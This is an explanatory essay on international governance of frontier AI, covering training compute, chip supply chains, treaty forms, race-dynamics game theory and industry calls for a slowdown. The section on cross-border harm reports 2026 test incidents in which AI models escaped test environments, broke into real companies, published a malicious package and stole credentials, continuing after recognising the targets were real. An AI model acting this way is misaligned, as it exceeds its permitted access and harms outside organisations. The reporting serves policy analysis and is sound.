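# International governance of frontier AI: the arguments, the objections and the political framing

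## What would international governance of frontier AI govern?

International governance of frontier AI means the rules, agreements and institutions states would use to jointly oversee or limit the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from shared methods for testing models to a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI research. They differ in which activities they would regulate and whom they would bind.

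Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer, whereas older AI systems typically did one. Definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Chinese and foreign experts contributed, also includes models that lead in a single specialised field, and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. The Conference's definition has no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and what it covers changes as the technology does.

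A moving boundary for frontier AI works better for analysis than for law, because an official deciding whether a company needs a permit needs something to measure. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train the model.

Some proposals aim only to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Even so, their rules have to apply to the earlier models that might lead to it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting AI's advance before it can automate AI research, because they think systems with that ability could produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

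### Training, chips and the companies that own them

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them to reduce the model's mistakes as the network processes an enormous body of text, images and other data that developers have collected. Bengio and colleagues say this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it further examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They then turn the model into a product by adding software such as a chat window, web access and filters. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and its developers still cannot fully predict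 how it will behave.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) The total follows from three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

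If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days, together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Regulators who know how many chips a company has and how long it ran them can use this formula to calculate an upper bound on the size of the training run without seeing any of the code.

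Chips are also easier to find than code. They are expensive and specialised, frontier training needs thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

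Most of the finished chips go to a few owners in one country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United Nations panel puts the shares at 75% and 15%, but it counts only the 500 largest known computing clusters in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Models come from a similarly small group. The panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that 91% of all these models came from private companies.

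A government that wanted to regulate frontier development could start from a fairly short list of factories, data centres and firms, and the US and Chinese governments have authority over most of the developers. But Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier developers, so regulators could learn little from chip counts alone about who is training what. Smuggling also hides some chips from regulators. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit that measures chips against Nvidia's H100) into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

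Another difficulty is that large training runs matter somewhat less than they did. Bengio and colleagues note that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more computation when they answer. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets less wealthy groups copy abilities cheaply, though it cannot advance the frontier by itself. Chips remain the most practical thing to regulate, but a regime that monitored only the largest training runs would miss a growing part of AI development.

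### Development, deployment and use

Governing development means regulating training runs, research and a company's internal use of a model. Governing deployment means setting conditions on release to customers or the public, such as requiring an outside body to test the model first. Governing use means regulating what people do with AI, whichever model they use. For example, a rule against letting software select human targets would bind armed forces whether they used a frontier model or a crude program from ten years ago.

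Internal use is the hardest of these activities to classify. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat it as a form of deployment, since the system is already doing real work. For a regulator, it has more in common with development, because outsiders cannot see it and companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones. Companies use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). During that time, the model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and wider access to the company's code and computers.

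National and regional laws differ in how they treat developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines "extensively", the key trigger term. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have allowed enforcement only after external release. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains. An international agreement whose duties began at release would also miss internal use, which is where the most capable models are first used.

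Rules on deployment and use also become much less effective when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it. This is one reason people who worry mainly about misuse may still want rules on development.

The World Internet Conference calls military use an important part of AI safety governance but leaves it out of its assessment.

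### The risks at issue

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Experts disagree sharply about it. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time could not cause loss of control. Later events have made that judgement look dated. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September, refers to capable systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they happened outside the laboratory,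 whereas most of the earlier evidence came from inside it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, and governments worry most about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations.

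AI could lead to conflict between states if it weakened deterrence. The possible causes of war that Scher and colleagues list include capabilities that would reward whoever strikes first. Another danger is concentration of power, in which a few companies or governments gain lasting control over everyone else. The United Nations panel warns that such concentration could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

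How people rank these risks affects which activity they want to regulate. Loss of control could begin inside a company before any release, so those who fear it most tend to focus on training and internal use. Criminals mostly need access to a model to misuse it, so conditions on release and security against theft matter more for preventing misuse. People who fear concentrated power may support or oppose an international authority over AI, since it would itself hold a good deal of power.

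### The kinds of international instrument

States have several instruments to choose from, and the differences in legal force between them are large.

| Instrument | What it is | Whom it binds | How a state takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A statement of shared aims or principles | Usually nobody, in law | Its leaders or ministers endorse the text |
| Technical standard | A detailed specification, for example of how to test a model | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Its experts or national standards body help to draft it |
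| Treaty | A written agreement under international law | The states, and sometimes international organisations, that consent to it | It signs and ratifies, or accedes later |
| Framework convention | A treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols | The states that consent to it; each protocol binds only its own parties | It joins the convention, then decides on each protocol |
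| International organisation | A standing body, usually the creation of a treaty | Its members, as far as the founding treaty allows | It becomes a party to the founding treaty |

A document's legal force depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as generally non-binding. The call that the Finnish president published is of this type, and it created no legal duty for the 22 leaders and ministers who put their names to it. But the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* cites the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong as a binding treaty. A declaration or pledge that creates no legal rights or duties is a non-binding commitment.

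A government usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it intends to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, and only ratification makes the treaty binding on it. The gap gives it time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that took no part in the negotiations can often accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. Many treaties come into force only after a set number of states have consented, and some require particular kinds of state to be among them. Drafters of an AI treaty could use such a clause to ensure that its limits bound no state until the United States and China had consented. A state may also enter a reservation, which exempts it from a provision, unless the treaty forbids this or the exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose.

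A treaty on frontier AI would place duties on governments, which would then have to impose them on developers through national law. Because so many frontier models come from private firms, the treaty's practical effect would depend mostly on those national laws.

The standard example of a framework convention is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set general objectives. The Montreal Protocol added specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances in 1987. This approach is attractive for AI because states could agree on institutions while they still disagreed about limits. The drawback is that a state could join the convention but none of the important protocols.

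### The range of positions

The most restrictive position is prohibition. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, with legal limits on training compute. They cite a 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people asked for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Supporters of binding oversight would let development continue under licences, inspections or an international authority. The President of Finland and the other signatories of the September call move some way towards this by asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Others would accept coordination through standards. The World Internet Conference, for example, proposes comparable safety tests, common ways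 of checking commitments and shared incident reports, without a central authority that could forbid anything. A fourth group would rely on national or regional rules like those in California, New York and the European Union. The last group wants no new rules, because its members think either that existing law is enough or that falling behind a rival is the greater danger. The United States government rejects international oversight, though that alone does not determine which rules it would accept at home. People also combine these positions. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose reaching a ban in stages, starting from the present situation.

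## Why do advocates say national rules are not enough?

A government can license, inspect or ban frontier AI development on its own territory without other countries' agreement. Advocates of international governance think this leaves four problems. AI systems can do damage in other countries. A company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Strict rules in one place can push development to another. And most of the people who bear the risk have no vote in the countries where developers create it. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and the remedies would need different numbers of states. Ending a race might take only two, but giving everyone at risk a say would take nearly all of them.

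### Harm that crosses borders

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI system that a company builds or tests in one country can seriously harm people in another.
2. Governments give more weight to harm at home than to harm abroad, so they require less precaution than the total harm would justify.
3. The countries at risk cannot impose precautions on developers outside their territory.

The conclusion is that those countries need an agreement with the states that host the developers.

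A self-interested government would do too little because it counts only the damage at home. For example, a safety measure might cost AI developers $10 million and prevent expected damage of $6 million at home and $30 million abroad. Such a government would not require the measure, although its total benefit is more than three times its cost.

The best evidence that AI can do harm far from its developers comes from 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports that the agents were trying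 to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident, a model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

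Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to gain further access. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

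In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. After further experiments it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It found no sign that the models were coordinating with each other, pursuing goals of their own or hiding what they did. These are the company's own accounts, and it revised the first in less than two months, which is a fair argument for outside investigators.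 Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to conduct one such investigation.

In a further case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

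So AI can damage outsiders before its developer has released it. The incidents are weaker evidence that this damage crosses borders, since Anthropic's July report did not name the three organisations or their countries. But anyone in the world can install a package from PyPI, so the location of the 15 systems was largely a matter of chance. The damage was also small. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case and that the economic cost was minimal. But he wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument for a treaty depends much more on forecasts like this one than on the harm so far.

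The countries at risk also have some power to act. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. This gives European regulators leverage over products, but much less over tests that a company runs in California before it has anything to sell. International law offers another route. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had caused to land in the American state of Washington. A government could try a similar claim over an AI system, but only after the damage had occurred, and it would have to prove which system caused it.

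A more serious objection to the argument is that good domestic law in a developer's home country would protect people everywhere. If the United States required its companies to seal and monitor their test environments, foreigners would benefit as much as Americans. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened had the environments been isolated from the internet as intended, and American companies have their own reasons to want such isolation. Cross-border harm makes an international agreement necessary only where a host government refuses to act, or where new developers appear in countries with weak rules. The risk of such harm most directly supports a minimum standard of containment and a duty to warn other countries about incidents, and less directly supports limits on how capable AI becomes.

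### The race as a two-player game

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to take more risk because rivals may get ahead. Advocates who argue from race dynamics rely on three premises: being ahead in AI brings a large commercial or military advantage, whoever slows down alone gives up that advantage, and all the competitors would be better off if they slowed down together. They conclude that nobody will slow down enough without an arrangement that binds the others too.

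Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory where each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the example below, two players, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose to slow down or race. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
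| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed.

Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking them, but a penalty can. Let x be the expected penalty for racing, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. If B slows, A gets 5 − x from racing and 4 from slowing. If B races, A gets 1 − x from racing and 0 from slowing. Slowing is therefore better in both cases when x is greater than 1. A punishment of 3 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of only 0.75, so both sides still race. A punishment of 5 with the same chance of detection gives 1.25,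 which is enough. Because the expected penalty depends on detection, such a treaty needs good verification, meaning methods for the parties to check that the others comply.

Now suppose that racing is itself dangerous. The lone racer still gets the market or the military lead, but it also runs the risk that its hurried system causes a disaster, so its payoff falls from 5 to 3. If B slows, A now prefers to slow as well, because 4 is more than 3. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 1 is more than 0. What A should do depends on what it expects of B. Let q be the probability that B slows:

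- expected payoff from slowing = 4q
- expected payoff from racing = 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Slowing is better when 4q > 1 + 2q, that is, when q is above one half.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side wants to break the agreement if the other is keeping it, and each fears only being left behind. If inspections or shared incident reports raise A's estimate of q from 0.4 to 0.6, A's best choice changes from racing to slowing, even without punishment. Assurance therefore matters more than punishment in this game, though punishment still helps. An expected penalty of x lowers the threshold for q to (1 − x)/2. A penalty of 0.4 is far too weak to stop anyone from racing in the original game, but here it lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

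Repeating the game also makes cooperation easier. Suppose the original payoffs apply, and each side slows until the other races, then races in every later round. A side that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in each later one, so cooperation holds as long as the chance of another round is at least one in four. But some people expect one round to settle everything, because the winner's AI would put it permanently ahead, leaving no later round in which to retaliate.

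The game that real players are in depends on what they believe about the danger. A leader who thinks AI is safe is in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the leader's scientific advisers think they are in the assurance game. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the existential threat a hoax and said he will not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution". For someone who holds that view, the lone racer's payoff is still 5 or more, and reassurance about China would not make slowing down attractive, though evidence about the risk might. The July incidents seem to have had this effect on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had long favoured faster development. According to Axios, Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

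### More teams and more information

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one affects the outcome. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets a payoff of 0.

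A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. They did this under three assumptions about what the teams know. With n teams, the results are as follows, and s can never exceed 1:

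- If the teams know nothing, even about their own capability, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With any more caution than that, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking.

Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

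| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less when it takes a risk. But when enmity is low and teams know only their own capability, a third team can reduce the danger, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can be more careful and still win.

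More surprisingly, openness can make a race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows it is behind also knows that it can win only by being reckless, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions. Information helped in the assurance game because it showed whether a rival was keeping an agreement, whereas here it shows how close the rival is to winning. An inspectorate would ideally confirm compliance without revealing who is ahead and by how much, but this would be hard in practice because a count of a rival's chips is evidence of both.

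The model does not include agreements. Each team chooses once and cannot watch its rivals and respond. The model is most useful as a warning of what competitors will do if nobody coordinates them, and as a guide to two things governments could try to change: the number of serious competitors and how much each would hate to see another win. Measures that shared the benefits of AI more widely would reduce this enmity, which would raise the equilibrium level of safety even without inspections.

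### The companies' calls for a joint slowdown

During 2026 the companies in the AI race began to describe it in much the same way. In June Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it thought the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Anthropic did not offer to pause by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. The pause could even make things worse if the company that pauses is more careful than the one that overtakes it.

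In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, not a request to slow down now. The signatories write that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

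By September some leaders wanted an actual slowdown. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards, and urging governments to make international coordination a top priority. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within a nine-hour period.

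Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about how advanced AI goes wrong from the weaker models of the time. He believes an extra year or two of research with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

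In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei also writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could spend up to eight months on extra safety work before their lead ran out. This explains why Anthropic wants a slowdown and also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips. The chip controls protect the lead that makes the delay possible. But they also give China less reason to trust an American offer of joint restraint, and the last step of the plan depends on that trust.

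These proposals stop short of the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He asks for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. OpenAI has put more emphasis on standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, proposes common measurements and incident reports under American leadership. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which endorses limits on how capable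 superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The companies' conduct is some evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that nobody can slow down alone. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a similar step at Anthropic, which wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. A leading company can evidently exercise some caution, but these pauses were responses to particular faults and are weak evidence of whether a company could hold back for a year while its rivals kept going.

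### Do the leading companies gain from regulation?

Critics suspect that the companies want rules because the rules would protect them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was making the case to stop open source and concentrate power with Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, everyone would know this was "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by firms to get rules that suit them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to moderate it.

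Regulation can protect incumbents from competition. A $20 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. Limits on the pace of development also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Incumbents can even cite the model by Armstrong and his co-authors as a respectable reason to want fewer competitors.

Sacks's test, however, cannot distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a player who truly prefers a joint slowdown will race when the others are free to. The rules a company supports, and whom they would hurt, are better evidence. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators at its own expense before any law required them, while the chip controls it favours hurt its foreign rivals and their suppliers. Even Musk's endorsement came from someone who sells Anthropic much of its data-centre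 capacity. Suspicion of companies' motives is a good reason to keep them from drafting the rules and to exempt small developers far from the frontier, but it does not show that the race is harmless. Karpf, who objects strongly to letting the industry police itself, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

### How much could domestic law do?

The four men who backed a slowdown on 12 September all lead companies that are American or, in DeepMind's case, have an American parent. The United States also has most of the computing power. Congress could therefore change the incentives for nearly all the leading Western developers at once, without a treaty, by imposing penalties on any that race.

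American companies may need a national law to slow down, even if they all want to. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce risk prosecution as a cartel, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid the pause that Anthropic suggested. Congress could grant an exemption or impose the limits itself. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws urged the companies to agree on a framework for pacing.

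By the end of September, the federal government had a weaker measure, an accord between Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. An accord without penalties does not change the companies' incentives in a prisoner's dilemma. It can still help if they are in an assurance game, as their leaders' statements suggest, because audits give each company some evidence about what the others are doing.

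Domestic law could thus provide most of what is needed to slow American companies while their lead lasts. After that, the race is between the United States and China, and American law cannot bind a Chinese laboratory. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart. This limit on American law is the strongest argument for going beyond national rules, but it supports a narrower agreement than many advocates want. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier development, and a worldwide institution would add little to it at first.

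### If AI is a normal technology

All these race models assume that whoever builds very capable AI first gains a great deal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a method is invented, people still have to build useful products with it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around those products, which is slow. A country that is a few months ahead in the laboratory gains little if its hospitals, factories and armed forces need twenty years to adopt the invention.

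Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences near the point of harm. For example, email filters can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. They favour improving resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted actors. They think this would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers and exposed to their failures.

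If they are right that falling behind is only a mild disadvantage, a player who slows while the other races might get 2 instead of 0. The lone racer still gets 3, because racing is dangerous. Slowing is then better whatever the other side does, by 4 to 3 if the other slows and by 2 to 1 if it races, so each side will be careful without any agreement. If the lone racer gets 5 instead, each side would still like to race while the other slows, but neither has to race out of fear of falling behind.

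The break-ins of 2026 support both sides. Anthropic's models mostly got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, and ordinary security, which Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, would have kept them out. But slow adoption did not protect the victims, because the models did their damage during tests, before any hospital or factory had decided whether to use them. Progress inside the laboratory also does not depend on adoption in the rest of the economy. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and Amodei believes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has sped up the whole field since the summer. The "normal technology" view is persuasive about the economic effects of a lead, which depend on adoption, but less so about cyberattacks, for which an attacker may need only a capable model and an internet connection.

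### Development that moves elsewhere

Strict rules raise the cost of developing AI in the country that adopts them. Some developers can avoid that cost by working elsewhere, and others lose business to foreign competitors that don't pay it. If the work shifts to a country with weaker safeguards, the rules have moved the danger and may have increased it. Economists call the same problem in climate policy "leakage", because a carbon tax in one country can shift steel production to another. Advocates conclude that countries should adopt common minimum standards.

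Leakage occurs when development discouraged by a national rule reappears abroad. The rule still reduces total risk if the share that reappears, multiplied by how dangerous it is there relative to at home, is below 1. For example, if 30% reappears and is twice as dangerous, the rule removes 40% of the risk it targeted. If 60% reappears and is twice as dangerous, total risk rises by 20% of the targeted amount.

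For frontier AI in the United States, m is probably low currently. A company can register an office in another country within days, but it cannot quickly move tens of thousands of chips, the power supply they need and the engineers who run them. The US government can also block exports of the chips. Rules that apply to every model on sale in a large market, like the EU's, give a company little reason to move, since it would still have to comply after moving. Smaller countries are more exposed, and a company's threat to leave can weaken a law even if no company leaves. The main weak point is models with published weights, which a team anywhere can develop further.

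Leakage would become more important if the United States and China reached an agreement. Developers and investors who disliked its limits would have a strong reason to look for a third country, and that country would have a strong reason to welcome them. A deal between the two powers might begin to slow the race, but for it to last, other countries would probably have to join, including at least those that make advanced chips and those that could host large data centres.

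### People with no say where the risk arises

About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States and about 17% in China. If frontier AI could cause a worldwide disaster, the remaining four-fifths or so are at risk from decisions by governments they have no part in choosing. This argument rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people seriously affected by a decision should have a say in it. National governments answer at best to their own voters, so on this view only an international body could give everyone else a say.

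The principle is too broad if it covers every decision that affects people abroad. American interest rates and European farm subsidies affect people all over the world, but hardly anyone thinks foreigners should vote on them. Defenders can restrict the principle to risks that are grave, irreversible and impossible for outsiders to avoid. Loss of control over AI would qualify if it is a real possibility, which many experts dispute.

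It is also unclear who would speak for these people. International bodies represent governments, and many governments do not represent their citizens. One vote per state would give Tuvalu, with around 10,000 inhabitants, the same weight as India. Americans also have little direct control over AI at present, because private companies make most of the decisions. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and lists time for public debate as a benefit of going slower, but so far he and a few other executives have mostly decided the pace themselves.

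People outside the two leading countries would not all use their influence to slow AI down. The September call for binding safety measures came mostly from European leaders, and neither the United States nor China joined it. But someone with an untreatable disease might prefer to go faster. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The argument therefore supports giving other countries information, consultation and a seat where states write the standards more than it supports any particular limit on development.

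## What forms could it take?

International bodies can do research, set rules, check that states follow them or share out benefits, and most proposals for AI combine several of these functions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, matched eight functions to the problems each might solve. In their view, monitoring and control over inputs such as chips would reduce rivalry between states, but agreement on the science or on safety standards would not do so by itself. A government that worries mainly about this rivalry therefore needs a different institution from one that worries about accidents abroad or wants a say in decisions.

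Most designs copy an existing organisation. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. But each earlier success had particular causes, and some of them are missing for AI.

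### A scientific assessment body

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate scientists to write a report, and outside experts comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the scientists. The delegates can change the wording, but only in ways that agree with the full report. This is slow, but a government that has approved the text cannot easily dispute the facts later in a negotiation.

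Ho and colleagues describe a Commission on Frontier AI that would assess what advanced systems can do, what risks they carry and how to reduce those risks. The UN's scientific panel on AI already does part of this job.

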